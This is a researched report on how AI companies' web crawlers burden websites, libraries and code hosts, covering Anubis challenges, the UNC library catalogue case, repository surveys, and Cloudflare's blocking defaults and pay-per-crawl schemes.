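| Slow phone | 0.7 seconds | 10 seconds | nearly 3 minutes |

The wait is longer than the computation because the browser must load the challenge and then the page. Zakaria estimates one to five seconds in total at difficulty 4 and five to fifteen at difficulty 5. Ryabitsev says difficulty 5 takes a phone a few seconds and makes it uncomfortably warm. A site could hardly raise the difficulty to 6 without losing readers, even though a well-equipped scraper would solve the challenge in only a third of a second.

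### Why a cheap puzzle still stops crawlers

Ormandy argues that Anubis cannot make crawling too expensive for AI companies, because they have data centres full of computing power. In his test, a virtual machine from Google's free tier calculated about two million hashes a second. At that rate, the machine could obtain a week's pass for each of 11,508 websites, his stand-in for every site that used Anubis, in about six minutes and at a cost he put at approximately zero.

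Ormandy's calculation assumes one pass per site. In a forum reply to Symbiote, a website owner with a scraper problem, NobodyNada pointed out that a scraper using 500,000 addresses would need 500,000 passes. Those passes would take 4.3 hours of computing and cost about 10 cents per site, or about $1,000 for all 11,508 sites. That total is much more than Ormandy's figure but still very little for a large company.

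Scrapers also pay little at kernel.org's higher setting. If they need a new pass for every four or five successful requests, they solve 400,000 to 500,000 challenges a day. Ormandy's free machine takes half a second to solve each one, so at NobodyNada's price of just over two cents an hour, the scrapers spend roughly $1.50 a day, or about 0.0003 cents per challenge. A reader who waits five seconds, and whose time is worth $30 an hour, loses time worth about four cents, some 13,000 times what the scraper pays per challenge.

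At kernel.org, Ryabitsev writes, crawlers stopped as soon as the site introduced Anubis, but after a few months they returned and began solving its challenges at difficulty 4. Raising the difficulty to 5 brought a few more months of relief before they solved that too. By August 2026, Anubis was stopping 66% of requests for commits and letting 33% through. Ryabitsev roughly estimates that only about 2% of requests are legitimate, so most of those that get through must come from scrapers.

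Anubis probably succeeds more because of the limits of the scrapers' software than because of the computation it requires. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* (jmason.ie, 2025) quotes an explanation that the most common AI scrapers can't run JavaScript at all, and many of the rest lack the modern features that Anubis needs. Anubis lets through a scraper that does solve the challenge, because it is by then "functionally a browser". On this account, Anubis works until a scraper's operator upgrades the software, and the computation matters little. That fits the traffic at kernel.org, where most requests still fail to get past Anubis. But it doesn't fully explain why difficulty 5 helped for months against scrapers that could already solve difficulty 4. Those scrapers may have been set to abandon pages that took more than a second or two.

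In January 2026, Iaso told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that Anubis was "mostly doing rate limiting", a more modest aim than making crawling unprofitable. A scraper that changes address every few requests must keep stopping to earn new passes, which slows it down even if each pass takes almost no computing. Fenzi's experience suggests that this defence has a limit too. He suspects that household devices solve the challenges for the scrapers, which would spread the delay over hundreds of thousands of machines and use their owners' computing power.

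In September 2026, Iaso's *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* announced an optional challenge based on Argon2id, a function that needs a lot of memory as well as processor time for each attempt. Such functions reduce the advantage that specialised software and hardware have over a browser, which in Zakaria's figures is 100-fold in speed for a dedicated program. A second of computation still affects a reader and a scraper differently, and a cheap phone may have little memory to spare.

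Much the same argument took place over email. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders solve a moderately hard computation for each message, which would take an ordinary person very little computing but a junk mailer a great deal. Hashcash, the email scheme that Anubis names as its main inspiration, dates from 1997. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes it as a way to limit abuse of unmetered internet resources. In 2004 Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam, given what spammers earned and the computing power they could steal from insecure home machines. Using data from a large internet provider, they found that a puzzle that hard would also prevent many legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of mail.

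A reader who solves the challenge once can use the same pass for a week, whereas an email sender needed a new solution for every message. But a reader who deletes cookies or browses privately may have to solve it on each visit.

### The readers' share of the cost

Zakaria calls Anubis a "regressive tax" because people with the weakest devices wait the longest. If sites using it issued a million challenges a day, and each took a reader two seconds, the delays would add up to about 23 years of human time every year. Nobody knows the actual number of challenges. The host receives nothing from the computation, whereas charging crawlers would bring it some income.

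The challenge blocks some readers altogether. Feed readers, which collect new posts from many sites, and text-only browsers usually don't run the JavaScript it needs. Zakaria also counts screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, among the blocked software, but most of them work through an ordinary browser that can solve the challenge. Ormandy investigated Anubis because it had stopped him from reading kernel.org without a desktop browser. SourceHut, which also uses Anubis, was looking at another program, go-away, in 2025, partly because it doesn't always need JavaScript.

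Anubis also blocks useful automated programs. In *distgit API and extras requests are blocked by Anubis*, a Fedora contributor asked for an exception for a tool that helps deal with software packages that no longer have a maintainer. Red Hat, Fedora's sponsor, made a similar request in *Allow Deptopia to scrape kojipkgs in order to do vulnerability management*, after Anubis blocked a program its security team used to track Fedora packages. Fenzi was making exceptions for people who reported such problems, but each one took more of the administrators' time.

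Other bot defences can also flag people who protect their privacy. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, says people using private windows or VPNs encounter block pages, registration walls and endless tests. It proposes anonymous credentials, which would let a browser show that it meets a site's conditions without revealing who is using it.

Country blocks affect fewer people but burden them more. PatronView probably lost few readers this way, but an open-source project may have users and contributors anywhere. Pagure's block shut out everyone in Brazil, including people who had never installed a proxy app.

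Hosts have other options, but these also have drawbacks. Fenzi rejected a login requirement for most of Fedora's sites because it would break automated tools, hide the code from search engines and conflict with the project's commitment to openness. He was also reluctant to depend on a commercial service such as Cloudflare, which might be expensive unless the company donated it. GNOME, by contrast, now has the CDN company Fastly filter its traffic, according to Ferramentas Linux's *Under Siege by Bots* (2026).

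Ryabitsev has started turning off some of kernel.org's features, especially for visitors who haven't logged in, to reduce the number of pages crawlers can request. Developers can still clone a repository and compare versions on their own computers, which uses their processor time instead of kernel.org's. But someone who only wants to follow a link to a comparison may now have to download the whole project first.

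## Libraries, museums and research repositories: what the surveys found

In April 2025, two organisations surveyed libraries, museums, archives and research repositories, the sites where universities publish their researchers' papers, theses and data, to find out how many had crawler trouble like that of the motorhome forum and kernel.org. The purpose of these institutions is to publish their collections free of charge. Most have small budgets, and some ran systems that crashed regularly even before the bots arrived.

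### Two surveys in one month

*Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports the results of a survey and interviews by the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that helps galleries, libraries, archives and museums open their collections to the public. The lab sent a short questionnaire to professional mailing lists, and 43 institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania replied, ranging from national libraries to small community organisations. It then held 17 interviews.

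The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), an international association, surveyed its members and received 66 replies, a third of them from the United States and Canada and another third from Europe (Shearer and Walk, 2025, *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*).

| | GLAM-E Lab | COAR |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 43 | 66 |
| Bot traffic | 39 had more traffic; 27 of them blamed bots and 7 suspected them | over 90% met AI bots regularly |
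| Slowdowns or outages | not asked | about two-thirds, or 80% |
| Taking action against bots | 32 (74%) | 75.5% |

Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories* adds that the bots often came more than once a week. Slashdot, summarising an article in *Nature*, says roughly two-thirds of COAR members had service disruptions, while Raskinet's University of Liège presentation, *Impact des crawlers IA sur les archives ouvertes*, says 80% had repeated interruptions. Repeated interruptions can't be more common than interruptions, so the two figures probably have different denominators. Some members seem to have skipped questions, because no whole number out of 66 gives 75.5%, but 40 out of 53 does. If 43 repositories had outages, they would be about two-thirds of 66 and about 80% of 53.

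Both groups used similar defences. COAR's members combined limits on request rates, firewalls, robots.txt rules and shared lists of permitted clients. The GLAM-E respondents relied mostly on firewalls, which they set to block particular IP addresses, companies or countries. Some blocked all traffic from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil. Almost all mentioned changing robots.txt, but nobody found that it reduced traffic much. Weinberg found no sign that bots treated openly licensed collections differently from others.

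### How far to trust the figures

Institutions chose whether to respond, and Weinberg expects a strong bias towards those with bot problems but doesn't say how many institutions the mailing lists reached. If the lists reached 500, and none of the institutions that didn't reply had a problem, the 27 that blamed bots would be 5% of the institutions reached, instead of 63% of those that replied. The same bias probably affected both surveys, so their close agreement on defences doesn't remove it.

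The GLAM-E figures are also weaker evidence about AI than Weinberg's summary suggests. According to the summary, 27 institutions attributed their extra traffic to "AI training data bots", but the survey question mentioned only "bot traffic", although respondents had been told in the questionnaire's introduction that the study was about AI. In the interviews, some institutions also complained about search engine crawlers, and Weinberg calls attribution "more art than science".

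Many of the institutions had no reliable count of bots. Google Analytics, like Gray's statistics at PatronView, leaves out the bots it recognises, so several collections learned about the traffic only when their servers failed. One institution's management had rejected a proposal for better monitoring the year before because of the cost.

Other bots were mistaken for people and inflated the visitor numbers. One institution first counted a million visits in March 2025, then cut the figure to 125,000 after removing suspected bots. A free collection has no sales to compare with its visitor count, and one respondent's board looked only at the total. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Web Traffic, AI Bots and Open Data* (2026) describes the same problem at a humanitarian data site that uses web traffic as its main measure of usefulness.

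Even so, the surveys show that the problems first reported in late 2024 were more than a few isolated accidents. They also include milder cases than those that owners publicise. Seven GLAM-E respondents were taking no action against bots, and some had found bots that made no noticeable difference to staff or readers.

### A thousand views of one collection

Neither survey had a comparison group, but the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill had an informal one. When bots overloaded its library catalogue, the campus security office asked its contacts at other universities about the problem. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem affected libraries and archives on those campuses but was not widespread in other university systems.

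Part of the explanation is the way people search a catalogue. Most catalogues let readers narrow a list with filters, which librarians call facets, such as language, date or subject. Take a museum with 500 objects online and ten filters, such as "has a photograph" or "made before 1900", each of which can be on or off. Each filter doubles the number of possible views:

> 10 filters: 2^10 = 1,024 views
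> 20 filters: 2^20 = 1,048,576 views

Each view usually has its own web address and links to the views with one filter more or one fewer. A crawler that follows every link will request all 1,024, about twice as many pages as there are objects, even though the unfiltered list already includes every object. If each page takes a fifth of a second to build, the 1,024 views need less than four minutes of processor time, but the million views need 58 hours. Letting visitors sort the results by date, title or relevance would triple both figures. Real catalogues have menus with hundreds of subjects, so the number of combinations is far larger, and a cache will hold few of them.

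Ordinary search crawlers get stuck in the same way. In December 2024, Google called filtered navigation "by far the most common source of overcrawl issues" that site owners reported to it. *Managing bots on your CKAN sites?*, a 2026 forum post about software for public data catalogues, describes one site that told Google's crawler to ignore such links. The number of the site's pages in Google's index fell from 152,000 to under 1,000 in about three months.

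A site can limit crawlers that ignore such instructions by refusing requests that combine too many filters. The museum in the example has one view with no filters, 10 with one, 45 with two and 120 with three. If it refused requests with more than three filters, only 176 of the 1,024 views would remain, and few visitors would notice.

### The catalogue at Chapel Hill

On 2 December 2024, at the end of term, students and staff at UNC started getting messages that the library catalogue was overloaded. *Library IT vs. the AI bots* (Panitch, 2025) reports 500 or more searches at once, compared with about 100 during normal heavy use. In the week to 4 December, the catalogue received 3.6 million requests from 207,351 addresses. The requests were labelled as coming from an ordinary browser and came through household internet providers such as AT&T and Comcast.

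The library first limited each address to 80 requests in five minutes, then to 60, but both times the bots returned at a slightly slower rate. Staff then looked at what the bots were searching for. The catalogue had received 11,329 searches containing "Finnish" and "music" on 4 December, compared with 15 in all of November. More than a fifth of the 648,861 requests on 4 December used at least 15 filters, while a person might use up to six.

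On 5 December, the library began banning addresses that repeatedly used too many filters. The limit was between 8 and 12 filters, depending on the traffic. Over the next full week, requests fell by 81%, to 673,031, although the number of addresses rose slightly. The average number of requests per address fell from 17 to three because the server banned addresses soon after they arrived.

This worked for nearly a month, until the bots switched to fewer filters and more addresses. The library then banned addresses in blocks of 256, and briefly banned all of China. The traffic moved to Brazil almost at once, and after a ban on Brazil it moved to other parts of South America and to Europe. The library licensed a commercial firewall for a year, but bots got through that too after a month. The seller's AI-based bot detection seemed to solve the problem, but it would have more than doubled the price,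 and the library couldn't afford it.

The library eventually added Turnstile, a free Cloudflare service that checks a visitor's browser, usually without asking the visitor to do anything. The server's load returned to normal within hours. Later outages stopped only when staff also restored the limit on filters.

The library hasn't published the price of the firewall, but Panitch reports that stopping the first wave took seven or more people almost a full week. Seven people working 40 hours each at $30 an hour would cost $8,400, and the work continued for months afterward. By comparison, if the 3.6 million replies averaged 100 KB, sending them would have cost about $32 at AWS's top rate.

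Readers had intermittent trouble for several days. Panitch says the catalogue never went down entirely, though Casden and colleagues recall deciding to block China partly because the catalogue "was down anyway". Few people have complained about the defences since then. Two reported problems with Turnstile in its first four months, and one reported the filter limit in five months. More people were probably affected. One of Weinberg's respondents believed that complaints reflected only a small part of the wrongful blocking at their institution.

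Institutions without such a team often pay another organisation to host their collections. One of these providers told Weinberg that it had raised its fees by 10% because of the extra traffic. All of its customers therefore pay for the bots, including any whose collections the bots have not visited.

Casden and colleagues think the timing strongly suggests a connection with AI training, but they could not trace the traffic to any organisation. The bots were good at avoiding blocks but very inefficient at collecting data, spending days retrieving the same records by different routes.

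### Reports from 2026

Neither the GLAM-E Lab nor COAR appears to have repeated its survey, so the evidence from 2026 comes mainly from people who run repositories. In June, the Texas Digital Library, which hosts repositories and other sites for libraries, held a conference session on bots. *Battlebots for Repositories* (Lauland, 2026) records that the problem was getting steadily worse. Traffic patterns that had been relatively easy to see in 2025 had become much harder to find. Browser checks still worked, though participants had some evidence that the checks were becoming less effective, as had happened with Anubis at kernel.org.

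Texas A&M University's repository at one stage crashed every night. Its staff blocked addresses by hand and added server capacity, and they now use Cloudflare, which the university's central IT department offered them. One participant asked whether libraries that add capacity are "just subsidizing big tech". People who came to a session about bots are no more representative than the survey respondents, but the administrators who described how the traffic changed had dealt with it in both years.

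Repository organisations have started to coordinate their response. COAR published a website of advice in January 2026 and warned that there is no "silver bullet" (reported by Goldenberg-Hart in *Dealing with AI Bots*). OpenAIRE, a European open-science organisation, set up a working group to collect evidence from repositories during 2026 and recommend a response by the end of the year (OpenAIRE, *Addressing the Impact of AI Bots on Repositories*, 2026).

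### The bots that libraries want

Unlike a commercial publisher, a repository can't turn away every bot that doesn't bring in money, because many of its readers find papers through search engines and other indexes. Dohe (2025), who runs digital programmes at the University of Maryland Libraries, describes in *Have You Proved You're Human Today?* how libraries spent decades making their records easy for crawlers to read. Dohe thinks this work has also made them more attractive to AI companies.

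Blocking harmful bots can make a collection harder to find. COAR (2025) warned in its April survey notice that some institutions were already shutting out directories, indexing services and aggregators, which let readers search the records of many repositories together. Blocking can also prevent preservation. Amell (2025) quotes the software developer Eric Hellman, who found that Cloudflare's blocking had stopped the Internet Archive from saving pages from MIT Press, a publisher of open-access books. If the publisher later removed or lost such a page, the Archive would have no recent copy.

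Researchers and schools can lose access as well. One institution told Weinberg that its partners used automated tools to build on its collection, and the tools couldn't get through a login page or a test for humans. Another learned that Cloudflare had mistaken a school for a bot. Its version of Cloudflare couldn't make an exception for a single address, so the institution could only tell the school to contact Cloudflare.

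Dohe considers a login requirement the cheapest and most effective defence, though it contradicts many libraries' commitment to public access. Most of Weinberg's respondents were reluctant to require one even if accounts were free, and some doubted it would keep bots out for long. Casden and colleagues report that some other libraries now require a login just to search the catalogue.

UNC has a less restrictive arrangement, which uses Turnstile only for filtered searches and exempts people on campus or on the university's private network. Others, including search engines, can still open a catalogue record or run an unfiltered search without the check. This protects the pages that take the most work to generate and that an index needs least. It is less useful for a repository whose visitors come for the documents. In spring 2024, before the attack on the catalogue, bots had targeted UNC's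 full texts and images, which preservation services also need to copy.

Some institutions would rather give AI companies a separate way to collect the data. OpenAIRE's group is considering shared gateways, so that companies wouldn't have to crawl thousands of repositories one by one. One of Weinberg's respondents rejected a similar idea for a single collection, because bots might ignore the alternative and crawl the pages made for people instead. Other libraries often told Casden and colleagues that they would gladly share their data in any format if that ended the crawling. They would first have to know whom to offer it to, however, and UNC, for example, never found out who was behind the searches for Finnish music.

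## Cloudflare: blocking by default and charging crawlers

The motorhome forum, PatronView, the library at Chapel Hill and the repository at Texas A&M all ended up relying on Cloudflare. Owners who never change their settings keep the defaults Cloudflare has chosen for new customers, so those defaults determine which crawlers a large part of the web serves. Since 2025, Cloudflare has also been building ways for owners to charge AI companies.

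### Defaults for new websites

On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare started blocking AI crawlers by default on new domains, in its words "unless they pay creators for content". Publishers such as Condé Nast welcomed the change. MarTech's *Cloudflare rolls out a way for sites to charge AI crawlers* pointed out that payment depends on AI companies taking part, and that a default block gives them a reason to. The owner of a new hobby site benefited more immediately, because Cloudflare turned away the training crawlers it recognised, even ones the owner had never heard of.

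A year later, in *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced separate controls for search, agent and training crawlers for all customers, including those on the free plan. They also announced new defaults for 15 September 2026. On new domains, Cloudflare would block training and agent crawlers only on pages with advertisements, which it would detect automatically. They called an advertisement "a signal that a website owner meant for a person to land there".

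That reasoning covers lost advertising income but not the cost of running a server. A page without advertisements costs just as much to send, and its owner has no advertising income to cover it. Under this plan, a new forum like the one for motorhome owners would have started with no protection from AI crawlers.

Cloudflare revised the plan in August, before it took effect. According to Lee's *Say it once*, new customers can now declare that they earn money from advertisements on a domain. Cloudflare then sets training to "Disallow", which blocks most training crawlers but lets some search engines' crawlers through. Customers who don't declare this start with no blocks.

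| Default for a new domain | Without advertisements | With advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| From July 2025 | Block on AI crawlers | Block on AI crawlers |
| July 2026 plan for 15 September | No block | Block on training and agent crawlers, on pages with advertisements |
| August 2026 revision | No block | "Disallow" for training, if the owner declares the advertisements |

Accounts of what happened on 15 September differ. Lacsina reported that morning, in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, that the July defaults were taking effect for new domains and for existing free customers who had made no choice. But Lee had announced the revision weeks earlier, and Cloudflare published its own account of the changes a few hours after Lacsina's article. Lacsina was probably repeating the July plan, which was still on Cloudflare's documentation pages. Under either version, a new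 site without advertisements does not block crawlers by default.

### What the free settings stop

The owner of an ad-free site can still turn on a block at no charge. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes four settings for training crawlers, available on every plan:

- "Allow" lets them all through, unless another rule stops them.
- "Disallow AI Training" blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's mixed-purpose crawlers can still fetch pages for search, but Cloudflare adds a request to robots.txt that they not use the pages for training.
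- "Block on pages with ads" stops both kinds of crawler on those pages only.
- "Block" stops both kinds on the whole site.

Since September, "Block" has applied to the mixed-purpose crawlers too. It didn't before, because stopping them could remove a site from search results. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites were blocking training, and Rijo reports that Cloudflare turned those blocks into the robots.txt rule, so the sites stay in Google's search results. Fewer than 1% of Cloudflare's sites block search crawlers.

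An owner therefore has to weigh a lower server load against staying on Google. If a site received 100,000 AI-crawler requests a month in October's average proportions, "Disallow" would stop up to 43,800 of them. "Block" would stop up to 83,000, because it also stops mixed-purpose crawlers, but the site would probably disappear from Google.

"Disallow" mainly controls what companies do with a page after they have fetched it. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple honour the request not to train on the page, while Microsoft plans to read the robots.txt rule from early 2027.

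According to Lee, Cloudflare lets a mixed-purpose crawler through only if its operator respects a no-training preference, lets owners opt out of AI summaries, shows which pages it made available for training, and demonstrates publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results. None of these conditions limits how often the crawler may visit or requires it to check whether a page has changed before downloading it again. They were designed to address owners' concerns about how their content is used, and do little to reduce the cost of crawler traffic.

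The settings also depend on Cloudflare recognising the crawler. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* explains that each block covers the verified bots in a category and some unverified ones that behave similarly. The settings do little against scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers on household connections, which is why PatronView and the library at Chapel Hill needed further defences.

### How Pay Per Crawl works

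Cloudflare announced Pay Per Crawl on the same day as the 2025 default block. Its purpose is to give owners a choice besides free access and refusal. A transaction goes through these steps:

1. The owner sets one price per request for the whole domain, decides whether to allow, charge or block each crawler, and connects an account with the payments company Stripe.
2. A crawler requests a page. It signs the request cryptographically, using a method called Web Bot Auth, so that Cloudflare can check which company sent it.
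3. If the owner charges that crawler and the request includes no agreement to pay, Cloudflare withholds the page. It sends back the price with the status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved for digital payments and which hardly anyone had used.
4. The crawler either leaves without the page or repeats the request with a header that accepts the price.
5. If it accepts, Cloudflare delivers the page with a confirmation of the charge. Cloudflare is the merchant of record, the seller formally responsible for the transaction, so it bills the AI company and pays the owner.

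An owner can set a price even for a crawler whose operator has no billing arrangement with Cloudflare. Cloudflare calls this the "functional equivalent" of a block, because the crawler can't pay. The price also acts as a block when a company could pay but won't. In both cases, Cloudflare's network sends the crawler a short reply, and the origin server does no work.

In August 2025, Cloudflare began letting all its paying customers add their own message to 402 ("Payment Required") replies, such as a contact address for licensing. Its customers were already sending more than a billion of these replies a day. Cloudflare saw this as a sign of "deep desire" for new ways to earn money, but the replies are only requests for payment, and the announcement doesn't give the number of payments made.

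Marc McCollum of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for independent creators, supported Cloudflare's model but thought it was "not obvious" that AI companies would pay, or that the scheme could work for every publisher (Bloomberg Government, *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They’ve Struggled to Block*, 2025). In September 2026, more than a year after Pay Per Crawl launched, Chowdhury still described it as a private beta.

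### Twenty thousand crawls at a fifth of a cent

Take a site that receives 20,000 crawls a month and charges $0.002 for each. If crawlers accept the price for 5% of those requests, the owner earns $2:

> 20,000 crawls × 5% × $0.002 = $2

| Share of crawls paid for | Pages sent | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 |
| 5% | 1,000 | $2 |
| 50% | 10,000 | $20 |
| All | 20,000 | $40 |

At AWS's top rate of nine cents per gigabyte, a price of $2 per 1,000 crawls would cover the egress charge for any file up to about 22 MB. Sending 1,000 text pages of 100 KB costs about a cent, and sending 1,000 files of 2 MB costs 18 cents. But covering three hours of the owner's time a month at $30 an hour would take 45,000 paid crawls, more than twice as many as the site receives.

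On a site with large files, refusing unpaid requests can save the owner more money than the paid ones bring in. If each of the 19,000 unpaid requests was for a 2 MB file, refusing them saves 38 GB of egress, which would cost $3.42 at the same rate for an owner who has used up the free allowance. A price that nobody pays suits an owner who wants the crawling to stop, but not a publisher who hoped for income or anyone who wants AI products to mention the site.

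The result can be very different on a large site such as PatronView, where Amazon's crawler was reading 3.5 million pages a month. A charge of $0.002 per page would come to $7,000 a month, about 2,000 times the cost of sending the pages. Nearly all of that would be payment for the value of the database. Amazon would more likely stop crawling than pay that much to one site.

A flat price can't closely match what each request costs to serve. On a code host, a crawler would pay the same for a short text file as for a comparison of two old versions that takes most of a second of processor time.

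Selling access can also create duties that free access doesn't. Bloomberg Government quotes lawyers who warn that a site charging scrapers may face different claims from its users or from copyright holders, and that companies selling personal information must follow state privacy laws. A forum's owner didn't write most of the posts or take the members' photographs. DeVault similarly said that SourceHut had no right to sell its users' data. A charge that only covers the cost of delivery is easier to defend to those users than one that makes a profit from their work.

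### Prices learned from simulated buyers

An owner who wants to charge crawlers has little information for setting a price. Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, observe that most publishers have no record of what crawlers will pay. They propose a program called the LM Tree, which learns prices by experiment.

The program starts with broad categories, such as reviews and news. In each category it offers articles at a range of prices and records only whether the buyer accepts. A language model then reads some articles that sold at high prices and some that sold only at low ones, and suggests a feature that separates them, such as whether the text discusses expensive graphics cards. The program divides the category by that feature and tests prices again in each group. If the best price is the same in both groups, it discards the division. Otherwise it keeps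 the groups and tries to divide them further.

Archer and colleagues tested the method on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site. The articles and the crawler traffic were real, but the buyers were simulated. HardwareLuxx wasn't charging crawlers, so the researchers assumed that the value of an article rose with the number of times AI crawlers had fetched it in 30 days:

> value of one access = $0.004 × number of crawler fetches

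The median article had five fetches, so at $0.004 per fetch its value was $0.02. Archer and colleagues chose that multiplier because they considered two cents a plausible price for the median article, but the price is an assumption and no crawler had paid it. Chowdhury's price of $0.002 for a training request, which comes from a sample file, is a tenth of that $0.02 and also hypothetical.

| Pricing method | Revenue from the test articles |
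|---|---|
| One price for everything | $160 |
| Separate prices for reviews and news | $179 |
| Separate prices for eight editorial categories | $189 |
| LM Tree | $264 |

The 65% gain over a single price shows that the program can find differences in value when they exist and the text reveals them. It doesn't show how much a real site would earn. If every simulated buyer had been willing to pay a tenth as much, the dollar amounts would have fallen by roughly 90%.

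The single price that earned the most was 5.5 cents, well above the median value of two cents. It brought in $160 from about 2,900 sales, so more than four in five of the 15,561 simulated requests ended without a sale. Because the highest-earning price also turns away most crawling in this model, an owner who charges for income and one who charges to reduce load could end up with similar prices.

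The assumption that frequent crawling shows high value is doubtful for the sites harmed most, because when crawling is free, the number of fetches partly reflects how carelessly the crawler is run. Under the formula, one access to a photograph that OpenAI's crawler fetched a thousand times from the motorhome forum would be worth $4.

Small sites would have trouble using the method anyway. At launch, Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl allowed only one price for a whole domain, and a site that gets a few thousand crawls a month would provide little data for working out several prices.

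### From paying for crawls to paying for answers

In July 2026, Cloudflare began to move from Pay Per Crawl towards Pay Per Use, which pays a website's owner when their content appears in an AI product's answer. According to PPC Land, the company is doing this because an AI product may crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never cite it.

Cloudflare started with two partners. Ceramic.ai, a search company, pays owners who have opted in each time their content appears in its results. It also reports the queries, the pages and excerpts shown, and the average position in the results to those owners. You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content as needed, without committing in advance. Cloudflare published no prices for either arrangement.

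Pay Per Use entered beta on 30 September. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the billing and payouts. The scheme pays for the uses "that buyers report" (Southern, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, 2026). A site owner can count crawls in a server log but can't see how often an AI product has used a page in answers, so has to trust the buyer's count.

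Charging per use instead of per crawl removes nearly all the income for a site that crawlers visit often and AI products rarely cite. A site that is never cited earns nothing at any price per use. Anthropic's search crawler requested 420,680 pages from PatronView in one week, which would have cost Anthropic $841 at $0.002 per crawl. If that week's 12 visits from Claude counted as uses, the owner would have received 2.4 cents at $0.002 per use. Claude may have used the site in more answers than that, and a real price per use would probably be higher than a price per crawl.

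Training widens the gap, because a scheme based on appearances in answers doesn't count pages that a model learns from without naming them.

Paying by use also removes the crawler operator's reason to crawl less. At $0.002 per crawl, the faulty crawler's 1.5 million downloads from the motorhome forum would have cost OpenAI about $3,000, giving the company a reason to investigate. Under Pay Per Use, those downloads would cost OpenAI nothing extra. Cloudflare is right that the number of crawls is a poor measure of a page's value, but it's a much better measure of the work a server has done. Owners of unmonetised sites mostly want to be repaid for that work or to avoid it altogether.

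Cloudflare is still pursuing charges per request. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) opened a waiting list for a service that lets owners charge for any page, dataset or software interface behind Cloudflare. Payments go through an open protocol called x402 and are made in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. By October the gateway was in a closed beta. It might suit a museum that wants to sell bulk copies of its catalogue data, but a hobbyist may not want to handle stablecoins for a few dollars a month.

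Google is piloting a payment scheme, and Microsoft runs a marketplace. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*, finds that these and Cloudflare's offers differ in what they pay for, how much control the site owner has, and what they report. Wikimedia Enterprise, which charges for reliable delivery of free content, is closer to a payment for service than any of these, but few sites are large enough to run something similar.

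### Really Simple Licensing and terms.txt

Owners can also state a price without going through Cloudflare. With Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open standard whose first full version came out in December 2025, an owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms. The terms can offer content for free, ask for credit, or set a charge for each crawl or each time an AI answer uses the content. They can also ask for a voluntary contribution, which suits free encyclopedias and other projects that can't or don't want to sell licences. The RSL Collective aims to negotiate for many owners together, as music-rights societies do for songwriters.

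RSL mainly deals with permission to use content. Like robots.txt, its file of terms doesn't stop a crawler that ignores it. To enforce the terms, a site owner still needs a server or CDN that refuses unlicensed crawlers.

Chowdhury's terms.txt, proposed in September 2026, combines a file of access terms, including prices, with a method of enforcing them on the site's own server. The file sets terms for each part of a site and each purpose. In Chowdhury's example, search engines and archives can read the articles for free, companies collecting training data pay $0.002 per request, and the premium section is closed to training. A crawler signs its request and states its purpose. The server checks the signature, the terms and any payment, then returns a demand for payment, a refusal, or the page with a signed receipt.

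The exchange can prove which company made a request and what purpose it declared, but it can't prove that the declaration was true or control what the company does with the page afterwards. Chowdhury also acknowledges that it can't force a scraper to sign its requests. An owner could require signatures for pages that take a lot of computing to serve, but ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either, so human readers would need another way to reach those pages.

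Checking requests takes little computing. On one processor, Chowdhury's prototype answered about 2,200 unpaid requests a second with a demand for payment. At that rate, it could refuse half a million requests in under four minutes. Building that many pages at a fifth of a second each would take about 28 hours. The test ran on a single machine without encryption or real internet traffic, so a working site would do somewhat worse. Crawlers' requests would also still reach the owner's server, whereas Cloudflare stops them at its own network.

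| | Who turns away a crawler that won't pay | What the owner can charge for |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Per Crawl | Cloudflare | Each request, at one price for the whole domain |
| Pay Per Use | Nobody, unless the owner also sets a block | Each use that the buyer reports |
| RSL | The owner's server or CDN, if it supports the standard | Each crawl or use, or a contribution |
| terms.txt | The owner's server | Each request, by purpose and part of the site |

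All four need AI companies to cooperate before anyone gets paid. Chowdhury's design also needs a payment service that both sides accept. It uses the same signature method as Pay Per Crawl, Web Bot Auth, which is becoming a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026. Chowdhury proposes a year-long test of the whole idea. If sites publish terms and receipts for that year and crawlers behave no differently, then an owner's own server isn't the place to change the incentives.

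### Depending on a company that sells to both sides

Cloudflare's free plan is probably the best protection available for most small sites. It needs no programming, and Cloudflare pays to answer the requests it refuses, so the site's owner doesn't have to. A forum's owner sees only their own site's log, but Cloudflare can learn about a new crawler on one site and block it on millions of others.

Cloudflare's size gives it influence that no hobbyist has. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". In July 2026, Cloudflare planned to block Googlebot on sites that refused training. By September it had a shared arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that kept those sites in search, described in Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026). The threat of a block may well have helped bring about the agreement, although Cloudflare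 dropped the plan as part of it.

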